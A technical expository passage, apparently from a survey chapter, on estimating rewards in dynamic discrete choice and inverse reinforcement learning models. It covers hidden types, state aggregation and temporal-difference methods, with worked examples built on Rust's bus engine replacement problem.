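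Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method differs from Arcidiacono and Miller's algorithm mainly in how the observer estimates the reward. It solves the decision problem again as it adjusts each group's reward, so it resembles the nested fixed-point algorithm with hidden types added. Like that algorithm, it is slow when there are many states but can estimate the reward better from few demonstrations than Arcidiacono and Miller's algorithm.

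Their method also groups demonstrations rather than people, which makes sense if a person's goal can change, as when somebody is in a hurry one day and not the next. If each person's goal is fixed, it is better to combine that person's demonstrations. A bus with one three-year history of two keeps and a replacement has a 64 per cent chance of being a lemon. If the next three years repeat that history, the chance rises to 76 per cent. Treating the two histories as separate buses would leave each at 64 per cent.

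### Hidden variables on a continuous scale

Many hidden variables, such as health or productivity, are continuous and change gradually, so grouping them into a few levels may be too crude. Norets (2009) develops a method for these cases in *Inference in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Serially Correlated Unobserved State Variables* and illustrates it with Rust's buses.

In his version, each bus has a hidden cost component that persists from month to month. Its expected value next month is ρ times its value this month, and replacing the engine resets it to zero. To calculate the likelihood of the recorded decisions, the observer would have to average over every path this component could have taken. For Rust's data, this can require integrating over more than 200 variables for each new guess at the parameters.

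Norets avoids the integral by simulating the hidden costs along with the parameters, using a Bayesian method called *Gibbs sampling*. The observer starts with a prior distribution for the parameters, then repeatedly draws each unknown from its distribution given the current values of all the others. After many rounds, the draws represent the combined distribution of parameters and hidden costs given the records.

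The evidence about a month's hidden cost comes from the months on either side and from the manager's decision that month. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the current draws of the cost are 1 unit for last month and 2 units for next month. Before allowing for the decision, the distribution of this month's cost centres on 0.9 × (1 + 2)/(1 + 0.9²), or about 1.5. If the manager replaced the engine this month, a higher cost becomes more likely.

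Norets simulates the difference in value between keeping and replacing the engine in each month, along with the parameters and the hidden costs and shocks. This difference must be positive if the manager kept the engine and negative if he replaced it, which is easy to impose. The parameters then only have to make the simulated differences plausible. Without these differences, a new draw of the parameters would have to satisfy an inequality for every decision in the data, because each decision must be optimal given the hidden costs and shocks. With more than 100 observations, none of the draws in Norets's experiments did so. Simulating the differences relies on another shock, which affects the current payoff but not the future.

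The observer still needs the agent's future values for each new draw of the parameters. Solving the Bellman equation completely each time would be too slow, so Susumu Imai, Neelam Jain and Andrew Ching proposed a shortcut, published in 2009. They apply the Bellman equation only once for each draw and estimate future values by averaging results from earlier draws, giving more weight to draws with similar parameters. The approximations improve as draws accumulate. Their theory doesn't cover samplers that also simulate hidden variables. Norets extends the idea to that case, using the nearest earlier draws instead of a weighted average.

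Norets summarises experiments on the bus problem and on a model of medical care and absence from work. The experiments show that ignoring persistence in the hidden variables can cause serious errors, and that his method is accurate and feasible. But the method still requires a lot of computation, because the sampler needs approximate future values for every new parameter draw and every observation. The observer must also specify how the hidden variable evolves, here with a normal distribution and a single persistence parameter.

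*Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Dynamic Microeconomic Models* (Blevins, 2011) uses *particle filters* for the same problem. These filters simulate many possible paths for the hidden variable and, with each new record, give more weight to the paths that fit it best. The method estimates each agent's path for the hidden variable along with the parameters.

### When the agent also chooses an amount

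So far the agent has chosen only between separate options, but people often choose an amount as well, such as when they decide whether to take a job and how much to spend. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends Arcidiacono and Miller's approach to these joint choices.

The observer sees what people spend in the job they chose, but not what they would have spent in another. If full-time workers spend more, they could be doing so because they have more income, or because people who feel like spending choose to work full time. Bruneel-Zupanc allows for permanent types and for a temporary taste for spending that affects both job choice and spending. He first uses the EM algorithm to find the types. He then separates the effect of work from the effect of taste by looking at whether people worked full time in the previous period. If changing jobs is hard, the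 previous job affects the current one. But among people with the same type, current job and recorded circumstances, including wealth, the previous job shouldn't affect current spending directly. Finally, he finds the reward that makes the estimated choices optimal.

The proof that this works requires at least six periods of records. It also requires that a stronger taste for spending always raises spending, whichever job the person chooses. This rules out some problems, such as deciding whether and how much to invest, because people who don't invest all put in the same amount, zero.

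Bruneel-Zupanc tested the method on 100 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 people, two types and ten periods. It estimated the share of the larger type at 0.601 (true value 0.600) and the discount factor at 0.948 (true value 0.950). For one type, the true effect of the taste for spending on the appeal of full-time work was 2.5, and the average estimate was 2.39. An observer who allowed for the types, but assumed that people chose their jobs before knowing their taste for spending, would have estimated this effect at 0.12. The observer could not have detected the mistake from the standard error, which was only 0.01.

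Each estimation took an average of 188 seconds on a laptop, 43 of them for the types. Solving the model once with a leading full-solution method took about eight minutes, and the observer would have to do this hundreds of times to estimate the reward. Bruneel-Zupanc bases his claim that his method is at least 200 times faster on this single solution, not on a complete run of the alternative.

### Starting guesses and local optima

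The EM algorithm can stop at the wrong answer. If the observer first guesses a replacement rate of 25 per cent for both types of bus, every bus is equally likely to belong to either type. The weighted counts then give 25 per cent for both types again, so the algorithm stops. Arcidiacono and Miller suggest starting with estimates from a model without hidden types and altering them slightly.

Even then, the estimates can improve slowly. In the lemons example, if the two guessed rates are very close, the gap between them grows by only about a quarter each round. The likelihood barely changes at first, so an observer who stopped as soon as it levelled off might conclude that all the buses were alike. In their simulations, Arcidiacono and Miller compared likelihoods 25 rounds apart and stopped only when the difference had been below 10⁻⁷ twice in a row.

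The algorithm may also stop at any of several sets of estimates. Arcidiacono and Miller prove that the set with the highest likelihood approaches the truth as the data grow, but not that the algorithm will find it. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many starting guesses and keep the result with the highest likelihood, but this may still miss the best estimates.

Fox, Kim and colleagues, in *A simple estimator for the distribution of random coefficients*, avoid local optima by using a linear regression. The observer lists many possible types in advance, calculates how each would behave, and uses the regression to find the share of each type that best matches the data. The shares can't be negative and must add up to one. However, the list has to include types close to the real ones, and the observer has to solve the agent's problem for each type, although only once.

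### How many types?

All these methods except the Bayesian and particle-filter ones require the observer to choose how many types or levels to use. Adding a type never worsens the best possible fit, so the observer can't choose the number from the fit alone.

A common rule, the *Bayesian information criterion*, subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log likelihood for each extra parameter. A second type of bus adds two parameters, a replacement rate and a share, so the log likelihood must rise by more than the logarithm of the number of buses. In the lemons example, three years of records raise it by about 0.02 per bus on average, so the observer would need nearly 300 buses for the rule to select two types. With 100 buses, it would usually select one, and the observer would again conclude that old engines are cheaper to run.

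The number of types the rule selects depends on the amount of data as well as the true number of types. Telling two types from three can take far more data, as in the lemon example. If the two models make different predictions, reporting both is safer than relying on the rule.

### Types that stand in for something else

The types may also reflect an error in the model. In the earlier example of a fleet on roads that change between good and bad, the observer might wrongly assume that each bus has a permanent type. With three years of records, the algorithm would then estimate a replacement rate of 14 per cent for half the buses and 36 per cent for the other half. These types would perfectly predict how many buses have zero, one, two or three replacements, even though all the buses are identical.

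If the company acted on this mistake, it might scrap the buses with the most replacements, even though a bus on bad roads today has a 46 per cent chance of being on good roads in five years.

The timing of replacements could reveal the error. With permanent types, the manager should be as likely to replace a bus's engine in both years one and three as in both years one and two. On the changing roads, 7.1 per cent of buses have replacements in both years one and three, and 7.6 per cent in both years one and two. Detecting such a small gap would probably take records on many thousands of buses, though longer records would make it clearer.

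Research on women's employment followed a similar course. Economists had long attributed much of the persistence in who works to permanent differences between women. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* describes a 1999 study by Hyslop, who found that these differences became much less important once he also allowed for temporary influences that fade over several periods.

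## When does sorting people or states into groups help?

Researchers sort agents into groups to try to recover a trait that nobody recorded, as in the search for lemons. They also merge recorded states when there are too many to treat separately, which discards information.

The EM algorithm revises each bus's probability of being a lemon every time the estimated reward changes. A simpler method would sort the buses once, before estimating anything else, and then treat the groups as known.

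### Sorting agents by their averages

Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2022), in *Discretizing Unobserved Heterogeneity*, study a two-step method of this kind, which they call *grouped fixed effects*. In the first step, the observer summarises each agent by a few averages from its record. For a bus, these might be its yearly replacement rate and mean fuel use. The *k-means* algorithm then sorts the agents into K groups. It starts with K trial centres, then repeatedly assigns each agent to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its agents, until no agent changes group.

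In the second step, the observer estimates the model by maximum likelihood. Each group has its own value of the hidden trait, and all agents share the remaining parameters, such as the cost of an engine. The groups stay fixed, so the observer doesn't have to alternate between estimating types and estimating rewards.

Grouping helps when each agent's record is short, because it pools the records of similar agents and leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. Giving every agent its own parameter, which economists call *fixed effects*, works badly with short records. If the manager never replaced a bus's engine in three years, the best-fitting parameter for that bus is an infinite reluctance to replace it. Noise in the individual parameters also biases the parameters that all agents share.

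Bonhomme and colleagues allow the trait to be continuous rather than limited to a few types, in which case the groups approximate it in steps. The method requires that the differences between agents come from a small number of underlying traits, ideally one. It also requires that two agents have the same traits if their averages would agree in an endless record.

The second requirement can fail if the observer chooses the wrong averages. A sound bus on a hard route might need new engines as often as a defective bus on an easy one, so the observer can't distinguish them by replacement rate alone. When agents' recorded circumstances differ, Bonhomme and colleagues suggest calculating separate averages for each circumstance, such as the replacement rate at a given mileage. The groups are then more likely to reflect the trait than how each bus was used.

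Grouping people by well-chosen averages can also use information that fixed effects would ignore. In one simulation by Bonhomme and colleagues, 1,000 people decide each period whether to work, and a single hidden trait determines both their wage and how much they gain from working. A fixed-effects estimator treats the wage and the gain as unrelated, so it estimates the gain only from whether people work. Bonhomme and colleagues instead grouped people by average wage and share of periods worked. With records of 5 to 30 periods, their estimate of how much working last period lowers the cost of working now was less biased than the fixed-effects estimate.

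### How many groups are enough?

Two things can go wrong in the first step. The averages are noisy, so some agents end up in the wrong group, and agents in the same group still differ. With T periods of records, K groups and d underlying traits, Bonhomme and colleagues show that the resulting error in the shared parameters is of order

1/T + K^(−2/d).

Suppose a bus's hidden quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each monthly fuel reading measures it with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The average of twelve readings then has a mean squared error of 0.25/12, or 0.021. Dividing the range of quality into two equal groups and using the midpoint of each gives the same error. With 48 readings, the mean squared error of the average falls to 0.005, and matching it takes four groups. Four times as many readings therefore justify only twice as many groups.

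With two independent traits, the observer would need a grid of 4 groups for the 12 readings and 16 groups for the 48. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of traits, so the method has its own curse of dimensionality.

Bonhomme and colleagues turn this balance into a rule for choosing K. The observer uses the variation within each agent's record to estimate the noise in the agents' averages, then chooses the smallest K for which the mean squared distance between those averages and their group's centre is no larger than the noise would explain. A stricter version requires the distance to be no more than some fraction of the noise, which gives more groups.

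If the trait is permanent, using more groups than the rule suggests mainly increases computing time. In the extreme, every agent has its own group and the method becomes fixed effects. But if the trait's effect changes from year to year, each group needs a new parameter every year, and too many groups make the estimates worse.

Adding groups can't remove the error of order 1/T, which comes from noisy averages. To reduce it, the observer can use the *half-panel jackknife*, which estimates the model on the full record and again on each half. If the bias is proportional to 1/T, it is twice as large in the halves. Suppose the full record gives 1.10 and the halves give 1.20 on average. Doubling 1.10 and subtracting 1.20 gives 1.00, which removes the bias. The corrected estimate is more variable, and the method assumes conditions were similar in both halves of the record.

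### Where workers choose to live

In a working paper with the same title, Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa (2017) tested the method on a decision problem like those in earlier sections. Each year, a worker chooses between two regions of the United States: the North-East and South, or the North-Central states and West. Higher wages raise his payoff and moving lowers it. His hidden trait is what he can earn in each region, which he learns only by working there. Some workers never move, whatever the wages.

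The study first fitted the model to survey records of 1,889 men, observed for 12.3 years on average. Only 1.5 per cent of the men moved in a given year, and 10.5 per cent moved at least once. The study then used the fitted parameters to simulate 500 data sets of the same size, with 16 years of records and earning power that varied continuously. K-means sorted the simulated workers by their average log wage in each region, and the rule for setting the number of groups gave about seven on average.

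The two-step method estimated most of the parameters with moderate bias, but did worse on the effect of wages on workers' choices. In a counterfactual in the simulated world, raising wages in the first region by 30 per cent relative to the second raises the long-run share of workers there from 56.7 to 58.2 per cent, and from 52.8 to 64.0 per cent among those willing to move. The two-step estimates understated this response.

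Two corrections together nearly removed the bias. One was the half-panel jackknife, and the other was to reassign each worker to the group that best explained his whole record, including his moves, and then estimate the model again. One round of reassignment was enough. However, the corrected predictions varied more from one simulated data set to the next.

These simulations test the estimator, not the model of migration. In the survey, men's wages didn't rise on average when they moved, although the fitted model tends to predict that they would.

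### Assigning agents or weighing the possibilities

In the fleet with lemons, the true replacement rates are 10 and 40 per cent. The table shows what an observer with a large fleet would estimate after using k-means to sort the buses into two groups by replacement rate.

| Years of records | Replacement rate, lower group | Replacement rate, upper group | Buses in the wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
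| 3 | 0% | 47% | 24% |
| 10 | 10% | 44% | 12% |
| 30 | 10% | 41% | 3% |

The three-year figures match those from assigning each bus wholly to its more likely type. The EM algorithm avoids this error with the same records, but k-means needs much longer records to come close to the true rates.

The jackknife doesn't solve this problem. Five years of records would give a rate of 51 per cent for the upper group, so the jackknife would lower the ten-year estimate from 44 per cent to 36. This overshoots because the bias more than halves when the record doubles, as is typical when a population has a few truly separate types and longer records soon make sorting mistakes rare. When the trait is continuous, the bias is proportional to 1/T, since some agents are always near the border between two groups.

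The EM algorithm has less of an advantage with a continuous trait, because its types are then an approximation too. When Bonhomme and colleagues also applied it to the simulated workers, its estimates were severely biased and highly variable with two types, but about as good as the bias-corrected two-step estimates with eight. The algorithm needed 27 rounds to converge with two types, 67 with four and 294 with eight, and took much longer than the two-step method.

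Fixed effects also gave similar results in this test and took only about 2.5 times as long as using seven groups. In a sample with ten times as many workers, they took nine times as long. So for these workers, with 16 years of wages each, grouping saved computing time but didn't make the estimates much more accurate.

Grouping made a much bigger difference in a test with less information about each unit, using a model of wages in which some firms pay more than others for the same worker. Bonhomme and colleagues used a correlation to measure how strongly high-earning workers are concentrated in high-paying firms. A firm's effect on pay shows up only when somebody changes firms, and in the simulated firms with ten workers, only two did. The true correlation was 0.50. Fixed effects gave −0.39, which has the wrong sign, while sorting firms by the distribution of their wages gave 0.53. Even with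 200 workers per firm, fixed effects gave only 0.34, while grouping gave 0.49.

Here the observer could sort firms using the wages of the workers who stayed, who far outnumbered the movers. Similarly, an observer with only a few decisions per bus but years of fuel readings could sort the buses by fuel use.

The estimates can be reasonable even when most of the assignments are wrong. In another version, the firms did fall into ten groups, and the observer knew there were ten. With ten workers per firm, k-means put 69 per cent of the firms in the wrong group, but the estimated correlation was 0.58, not far from the true 0.50. With 200 workers per firm, 7.5 per cent of the firms were in the wrong group and the estimate was 0.49. The harm from a wrong assignment depends mostly on how different the groups are, and a firm is most likely to end up in a group that resembles its own. But such assignments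 are not a sound basis for deciding how to treat a particular firm.

Grouping worked less well when firms had a second hidden trait. In one set of simulations, firms differed both in pay and in how much they attracted high-earning workers, and the true correlation was 0.14. With 200 workers per firm, the usual rule gave about 21 groups and an estimate of 0.37. A stricter threshold gave about 134 groups and an estimate of 0.20, which the jackknife reduced to 0.15. With only one trait and the same true correlation, eleven groups were enough to give an estimate of 0.14.

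### What merging states hides

When there are too many recorded states, the observer can also merge some of them, which is called *state aggregation*. Rust did this when he divided mileage into bins. Narrower bins lose less information, but *Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models* (2019) points out that dividing continuous variables finely creates a very large state space and makes estimation extremely computationally demanding.

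Merging the wrong states can turn a recorded variable into a hidden one. Suppose a bus engine has low, medium or high mileage. If the manager keeps it, it moves up one level each year until it reaches high mileage, where it stays. If he replaces it, the bus starts the next year with a low-mileage engine. He replaces 5 per cent of low-mileage engines, 20 per cent of medium-mileage ones and 50 per cent of high-mileage ones. With β = 0.9, the same replacement cost at every level and no running cost at low mileage, Hotz and Miller's formula gives a replacement cost of 4.19, in units of the choice shocks, and yearly running costs of 0.73 at medium mileage and 2.12 at high mileage.

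Now suppose the observer merges low and medium mileage into a single state. In a garage that has been running for a long time, the manager replaces 12 per cent of the engines in this merged state each year. Of those he keeps, 44 per cent have high mileage by the next year, but this is the wrong probability for every individual engine. If he keeps an engine that he installed last year, it cannot reach high mileage next year, while one in its second year in the merged state is certain to.

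This breaks the *Markov property*, the assumption that the current state and action contain everything in the record that helps to predict the next state. Every method so far has relied on this assumption for the states that the agent acts on. The engine's exact level, which the observer recorded and then discarded, is now a hidden state because it persists, the manager acts on it and his actions change it.

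As a result, the observer infers the wrong reward. The observer concludes that replacing an engine costs 2.52 units more than running one in the merged state for a year, when the true difference is 3.83 on average. In the merged model, a new engine has a 44 per cent chance of reaching high mileage within a year of use, so it seems a worse purchase than it is. To explain why the manager buys new engines anyway, the observer underestimates the extra cost of replacement.

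An observer can check for this problem by testing whether last year's record helps to predict what happens next. In the example, the manager replaces 5 per cent of engines in the merged state if he also replaced the previous one last year, and 20 per cent if he didn't. Rust suspected lasting differences between buses when past decisions helped to predict new ones, but an overly coarse grid can have the same effect, so a finer grid is worth trying before a search for hidden types. The direction of the effect can also help to distinguish the two causes, because a recent replacement makes another one more likely if some buses are lemons, but less likely in this example. Rust's finer grid gave practically the same replacement probabilities, so the width of his bins probably didn't cause the pattern he found.

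### Merging states with similar values

Researchers have often chosen which states to merge by judgement. Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023), in *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the agent's behaviour instead. They first estimate Q(s,a) for every state and action with an existing IRL method that uses neural networks. They then measure the distance between two states by the largest difference in their Q-values across actions, and group the states with k-means.

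The last step estimates the reward with Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm, treating each group as one state. Each group's reward and transition probabilities are averages over the states in it. If a million states become a hundred groups, each step of Newton's method solves a hundred equations instead of a million. The last step also uses a reward formula with few parameters, so it should need less data than a neural network if the formula is roughly right.

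Geng and colleagues prove a bound on the error that merging states would cause even with unlimited data. The squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the largest distance between any state's Q-values and those of its group's representative. Using more groups reduces this error but increases computation and leaves fewer observations in each group. Geng and colleagues demonstrate the method on Rust's bus problem and on a simplified model of airlines deciding which markets to enter.

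With the three mileage levels, the distance is 1.56 between low and medium and 1.39 between medium and high. If the observer allows only two groups, k-means merges medium and high. The estimated replacement cost is then 4.78, closer to the true 4.19 than when the observer merged low and medium. But the estimated yearly running cost of the merged engines is 2.47, while the true average is 1.59, so merging the closest states doesn't help much when even those are far apart.

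The distances also depend on the assumptions in the first step. Comparing Q-values across states requires an anchor action or something similar, so a wrong anchor can lead to the wrong groups. Geng and colleagues can use any IRL method that estimates Q well, but switching methods doesn't avoid this problem.

Grouping states by their Q-values can also make counterfactual predictions wrong, because two states can have the same Q-values for different reasons. One engine might be expensive to run this year but likely to last, while another is cheap to run now but about to wear out. Merging them doesn't distort predictions of the manager's current choices. But if the company halved its running costs, he would save more this year on the first engine, and the merged model would treat the two as identical.

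### Splitting states where behaviour differs

The observer can also start with a single group and split it only where the records support a split. *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models in High-Dimensional Settings* (Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan, 2023) uses this approach for problems with a few variables of interest and many others that might matter. For a software subscription, the variables of interest might be prices and product features, and the others might include inflation, reviews, and each customer's detailed usage records. There is no theory of how these other variables affect the decision to renew, but ignoring them could bias the estimated effect of price.

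The algorithm leaves the variables of interest unchanged and sorts the combinations of the other variables into groups. At each step it tries every way of splitting an existing group in two along one variable, such as usage above or below ten hours a month. It keeps the split that most improves a score, and repeats this until no split improves the score or the observer stops it. If it sorted the combinations of ten extra variables in the bus problem into five groups, Rust's 90 mileage bins would become 450 states. Without grouping, there would be 90 states for every combination of the ten variables.

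The score measures how well the groups predict the recorded choices. Suppose the observer has 200 records of engines at the same mileage, half from winter and half from summer. The manager replaced 40 of the engines in winter and 10 in summer. With one group, the predicted replacement rate is 25 per cent and the log likelihood of the choices is −112.5. Splitting by season raises the log likelihood to −99.8. The calculation uses only frequencies, so the algorithm can test thousands of splits without solving the manager's decision problem.

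A second part of the score measures how well the groups predict the next state. This is necessary for cases like the long and short bus routes, where the manager made the same choices but engines wore out at different rates. Choices alone give no basis for separating the routes, and merging them gave the wrong running costs. The observer sets the relative weight of the two parts by cross-validation, testing different weights on records the algorithm didn't use to form the groups.

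Barzegary and Yoganarasimhan also give three conditions under which merging states does no harm. For every value of the variables of interest, all the states in a group must have the same choice probabilities and the same probabilities of moving to every other state. The agent must also be equally likely to arrive at each of them from any given state. They call such a grouping a *perfect discretization* and show that a model using it is equivalent to the original. The merged mileage levels fail all three conditions.

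They tested the algorithm on simulated versions of the bus problem with ten extra variables, in twelve scenarios that varied how these variables affected costs and wear and how they changed over time. Partitioning helped to recover the true parameters and reduced bias compared with ignoring the extra variables. In a second set of simulations, including transitions in the score improved the groups, though how much depended on how informative the transitions were. However, ignoring the variables is a weak baseline, because the simulated manager was responding to them. The results show that a data-driven partition is better than none, but not that it is better than Geng and colleagues' method or a flexible model of the full state.

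Once the groups are fixed, the observer can use any of the estimators from earlier sections. They can also solve the whole decision problem for a counterfactual, which would have been impossible with the original states. Another advantage of the separation over Geng and colleagues' method is that the splits don't depend on an anchor or a formula for the reward.

The algorithm can still choose bad groups. If the manager had replaced 27 engines in winter and 23 in summer, a difference that could easily be chance, splitting by season would raise the log likelihood by 0.2. The observer therefore has to stop the algorithm before it fits noise. The algorithm also considers one split at a time, so it can miss variables that matter only in combination. Suppose the manager replaces more engines in winter on hilly routes and more in summer on flat ones. If the two effects cancel out, neither season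 nor terrain improves the predictions by itself, and the algorithm may never try them together.

A perfect grouping may not exist. If running costs rise smoothly with temperature, any group that covers a range of temperatures combines engines with different costs. Using more groups reduces this error but leaves fewer records in each.

Splitting on recorded variables can also make an unrecorded one harder to notice. In the fleet with lemons, the overall replacement rate falls with engine age, so the algorithm would split on age if age were one of the extra variables. The observer would again conclude that old engines are cheaper to run.

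## How are rewards estimated when the state space is too large to list?

An observer can merge states into groups, giving every state in a group the same value, or fit a function that estimates values from the recorded variables, such as mileage, season and oil pressure. The function returns a value for any combination of these variables, even one that never appears in the records. With ten variables at ten levels each, a table of values has ten billion entries, while a quadratic function of the same variables has 66 coefficients. A neural network has more parameters, but their number depends on the network's design, not on the number of states.

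The records don't contain the values of any states, so the observer can't fit the value function by ordinary regression. The observer has only the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one state to the values of the states that follow. The fitted function therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which makes it easy to fit the wrong function.

### Why squared one-step errors mislead

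For each recorded step, the observer can compute a one-step error,

r(s,a) + βV(s′) − Q(s,a),

where s′ is the next state in the records. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the *temporal-difference error*. If the values are right, the errors at any given state and action average zero. It therefore seems natural to adjust the function until the squared errors are as small as possible, but this gives the wrong answer whenever chance affects the next state.

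Suppose a company runs a bus for one more year at no cost, then sells it for 10 if the engine is sound and 0 if it is worn out. The two outcomes are equally likely, and there is no discounting. The bus is worth 5 now and either 10 or 0 next year, depending on the engine. With these values, the error is zero at the sale but +5 or −5 in the first step, so the squared errors sum to 25 per bus.

Suppose the observer values a sound engine at 7.5 and a worn one at 2.5. Each sale is then off by 2.5, and so is each first step, but the squared errors come to only 6.25 + 6.25 = 12.5. No other values give a smaller total, so the least-squares estimate for a sound engine is a quarter too low, and more records would not correct it.

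The average squared error is the square of the average error, which the observer wants to reduce to zero, plus β² times the variance of the next state's value. The fitting procedure can reduce this second term by making good and bad outcomes look more alike than they are.

If an observer could draw the next state twice from the same starting point, they could multiply the two errors instead of squaring one. In the example, the product would be +25 or −25 with equal probability, which averages to the correct value of zero. But the records contain only one next state for each decision, a limitation known as the *double-sampling problem*. With Rust's 90 mileage bins, the observer can average over the many buses that pass through the same bin, but in a large state space hardly any state appears twice.

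### Estimating future totals by regression

*Temporal-Difference estimation of dynamic discrete choice models*, by Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt, extends the two-step CCP estimator to large state spaces. That estimator needs the expected discounted total of each reward feature, R(s,a), and of the future shocks. They approximate these totals with fitted functions, using only the recorded steps from one state and action to the next, instead of solving for them with the transition probabilities.

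Their faster method, the *linear semi-gradient*, writes R(s,a) as a weighted sum of basis functions φⱼ(s,a), such as mileage, its square and its product with the action. It chooses the weights so that, for every basis function,

average of φⱼ(s,a) × [ f(s,a) + βR(s′,a′) − R(s,a) ] = 0,

where f is the feature and s′ and a′ are the next recorded state and action. The error in the brackets isn't squared, so the variance doesn't enter. With one basis function for each state of the bus awaiting sale, the condition makes the errors average zero in each state, which gives the correct values of 5, 10 and 0.

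These are linear equations, one per basis function, and a computer can solve a few dozen of them almost instantly. The main weakness is that accuracy depends on the choice of functions. If no weighted sum of them matches R exactly, the error can be up to 1/(1 − β) times that of the closest possible match, or 20 times when β is 0.95.

*Approximate value iteration* uses a general prediction method, such as a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so the observer doesn't have to choose basis functions. The observer starts with a guess at R and calculates f(s,a) + βR(s′,a′) for each recorded step. The random forest learns to predict this number from s and a, and its predictions become R for the next round. Because the old R stays fixed during each round, the forest can't reduce the variance of its targets and predicts their average. For the bus awaiting sale, the first round gives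 the correct values of sound and worn engines, and the second gives 5 for the bus today.

Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest 20 rounds. With β = 0.95, this is only guaranteed to shrink the error in the starting guess to a little over a third of its original size. They therefore recommend starting from the average reward divided by 1 − β, which is already about right for many states.

Repeated fitting of this kind can move the estimates further from the true values each round, even when the fitted function could represent those values exactly. Suppose new buses become old after a year and then stay old, and neither kind costs anything to run, so both have a true value of zero. The fitted function can only give new buses a value of w and old buses 2w, which is correct when w = 0. Starting from w = 1 with β = 0.95, the target for both is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. If the records contain equal numbers of new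 and old buses, the best fit is w = 1.14, and each further round raises w by another 14 per cent.

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* criticises approximate value iteration for this instability. Adusumilli and Eckardt prove that it does not occur if two conditions hold. The prediction method must be flexible enough to fit each round's targets, and the records must come from the long-run distribution of states. In the example, long-run records would cover almost only old buses, and w would shrink by 5 per cent a round. The second condition is restrictive because many data sets begin when the agents are new to the problem.

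Both methods need estimates of the choice probabilities to calculate the future shocks, but errors in these estimates have little effect. The observer averages −log π over the actions the agent took, and the true probabilities minimise that average, so it changes little near them. If the manager replaces half the high-mileage engines and the observer estimates 40 per cent, the average shock is 0.71 instead of 0.69.

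Errors in R matter more because, with continuous variables, they can make the estimated reward converge more slowly than an ordinary regression coefficient, which leaves the usual standard errors too small. Adusumilli and Eckardt therefore add a correction that multiplies each one-step error by a weight. The weight measures how much a mistake in R at that point would move the reward estimate, including through earlier decisions that led there, and is found by the same kind of calculation run backwards in time. If R is right, the one-step errors average zero, so the correction changes nothing on average.

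The methods were tested on 3,000 simulated firms that decide whether to enter a market, with two periods of records for each firm. The state consists of five continuous variables and the firm's last decision, and the profit function has seven unknown parameters. The table shows the mean squared error, summed over the parameters, in 1,000 simulations.

| Method | Total mean squared error | Seconds per estimate |
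|---|---|---|
| Linear semi-gradient | 0.090 | 0.3 |
| Linear semi-gradient, corrected | 0.105 | 3.7 |
| Approximate value iteration | 0.067 | 45 |
| Approximate value iteration, corrected | 0.097 | 77 |
| Two-step CCP with a coarse grid | 1.109 | 0.9 |

The grid method did worst on the profit parameters. For one with a true value of −1.00, the average estimate was −0.40. But the grid was very coarse, because Adusumilli and Eckardt split variables at their medians and then combined two of them to avoid empty cells. A grid built from the agents' behaviour, as in the previous section, might have done better. The correction slightly increased the error, because there was little bias to remove and splitting the sample in two added noise.

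The choice of basis functions mattered more in a second test, with five competing firms. The true effect of competitors was 1. With records from 1,000 markets, the average estimate was 0.90 using a quadratic and 0.51 using a fourth-order polynomial. With 3,000 markets, the averages were 0.96 and 0.82. Adusumilli and Eckardt suggest choosing between basis functions by comparing their one-step errors on records not used for fitting. This method selected the quadratic every time. It compares squared errors, so in principle the variance problem could affect it too.

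### Subtracting the variance

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain keep the squared error but estimate the variance and take it away. Their algorithm, GLADIUS, trains two neural networks. One represents Q(s,a). The other, ζ(s,a), predicts the value of the next state. The average squared gap between that prediction and the value of the state that followed is the variance, so

squared Bellman error = average squared one-step error − β² × average of [V(s′) − ζ(s,a)]².

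For the bus awaiting sale, the correct values have squared errors of 25 and a variance of 25, so subtracting the variance leaves zero. The misleading values of 7.5 and 2.5 have squared errors of 12.5 and a variance of 6.25, which leaves 6.25, so the correct values now have the smaller remaining error.

GLADIUS searches for the Q that makes the recorded choices most likely while keeping the squared Bellman error low for the anchor action, whose reward the observer must know. It alternates between improving ζ with Q fixed and improving Q with ζ fixed. The estimated reward is Q(s,a) − βζ(s,a), and the observer never models the transitions. When an action always leads to the same next state, the variance is zero and the observer doesn't need ζ during training.

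Only steps where the agent took the anchor action contribute to the Bellman part of the objective. If replacing an engine is the anchor, an observer with Rust's data would have just 60 such steps among more than 8,000 observations. Making the other action the anchor would require knowing the running costs, which the observer is trying to estimate.

Training a neural network usually isn't guaranteed to find the best fit. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain prove that it will under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the objective to be steeper the further it is from its minimum, so training can't get stuck at a local minimum with a worse fit. The error in Q shrinks with the square root of the number of observations and the fourth root of the number of training steps, so halving the part due to unfinished training takes 16 times as many steps.

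The proof also assumes that the network can adjust its output separately at every state-action pair used in the objective, which requires at least as many parameters as there are such pairs. This is realistic with 20 mileages, but not in the paper's largest simulation, which has 80,000 training observations and 101 state variables. Nearly every observation there is a different state, while a network of the size the paper describes, with one input per variable, has about 1,150 parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why GLADIUS did well in that simulation.

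The simulations use a version of the bus problem with 20 mileage levels, running costs that rise by 1 per level and a replacement cost of 5. With 50 buses, each observed for 100 periods, GLADIUS's average error in the reward was 3.4 per cent. The nested fixed-point algorithm had an error of 3.6 per cent, even though it was given the correct cost formula and transition probabilities. With 5,000 buses, the errors were 0.12 and 0.40 per cent respectively.

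GLADIUS, which uses a neural network, surprisingly had a lower error than the nested fixed-point algorithm, which starts with the correct formula. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain attribute this to their error measure, which gives most weight to the states the manager visits most. Those states were nearly all at low mileages because he usually replaced the engine early. At the tenth mileage level, which didn't appear in the records they examined, the true running cost was 10, while GLADIUS estimated 9.36 and the nested fixed-point algorithm 10.12. The correct formula is still an advantage for predicting what would happen if engines ran longer, because that requires the costs at high mileages.

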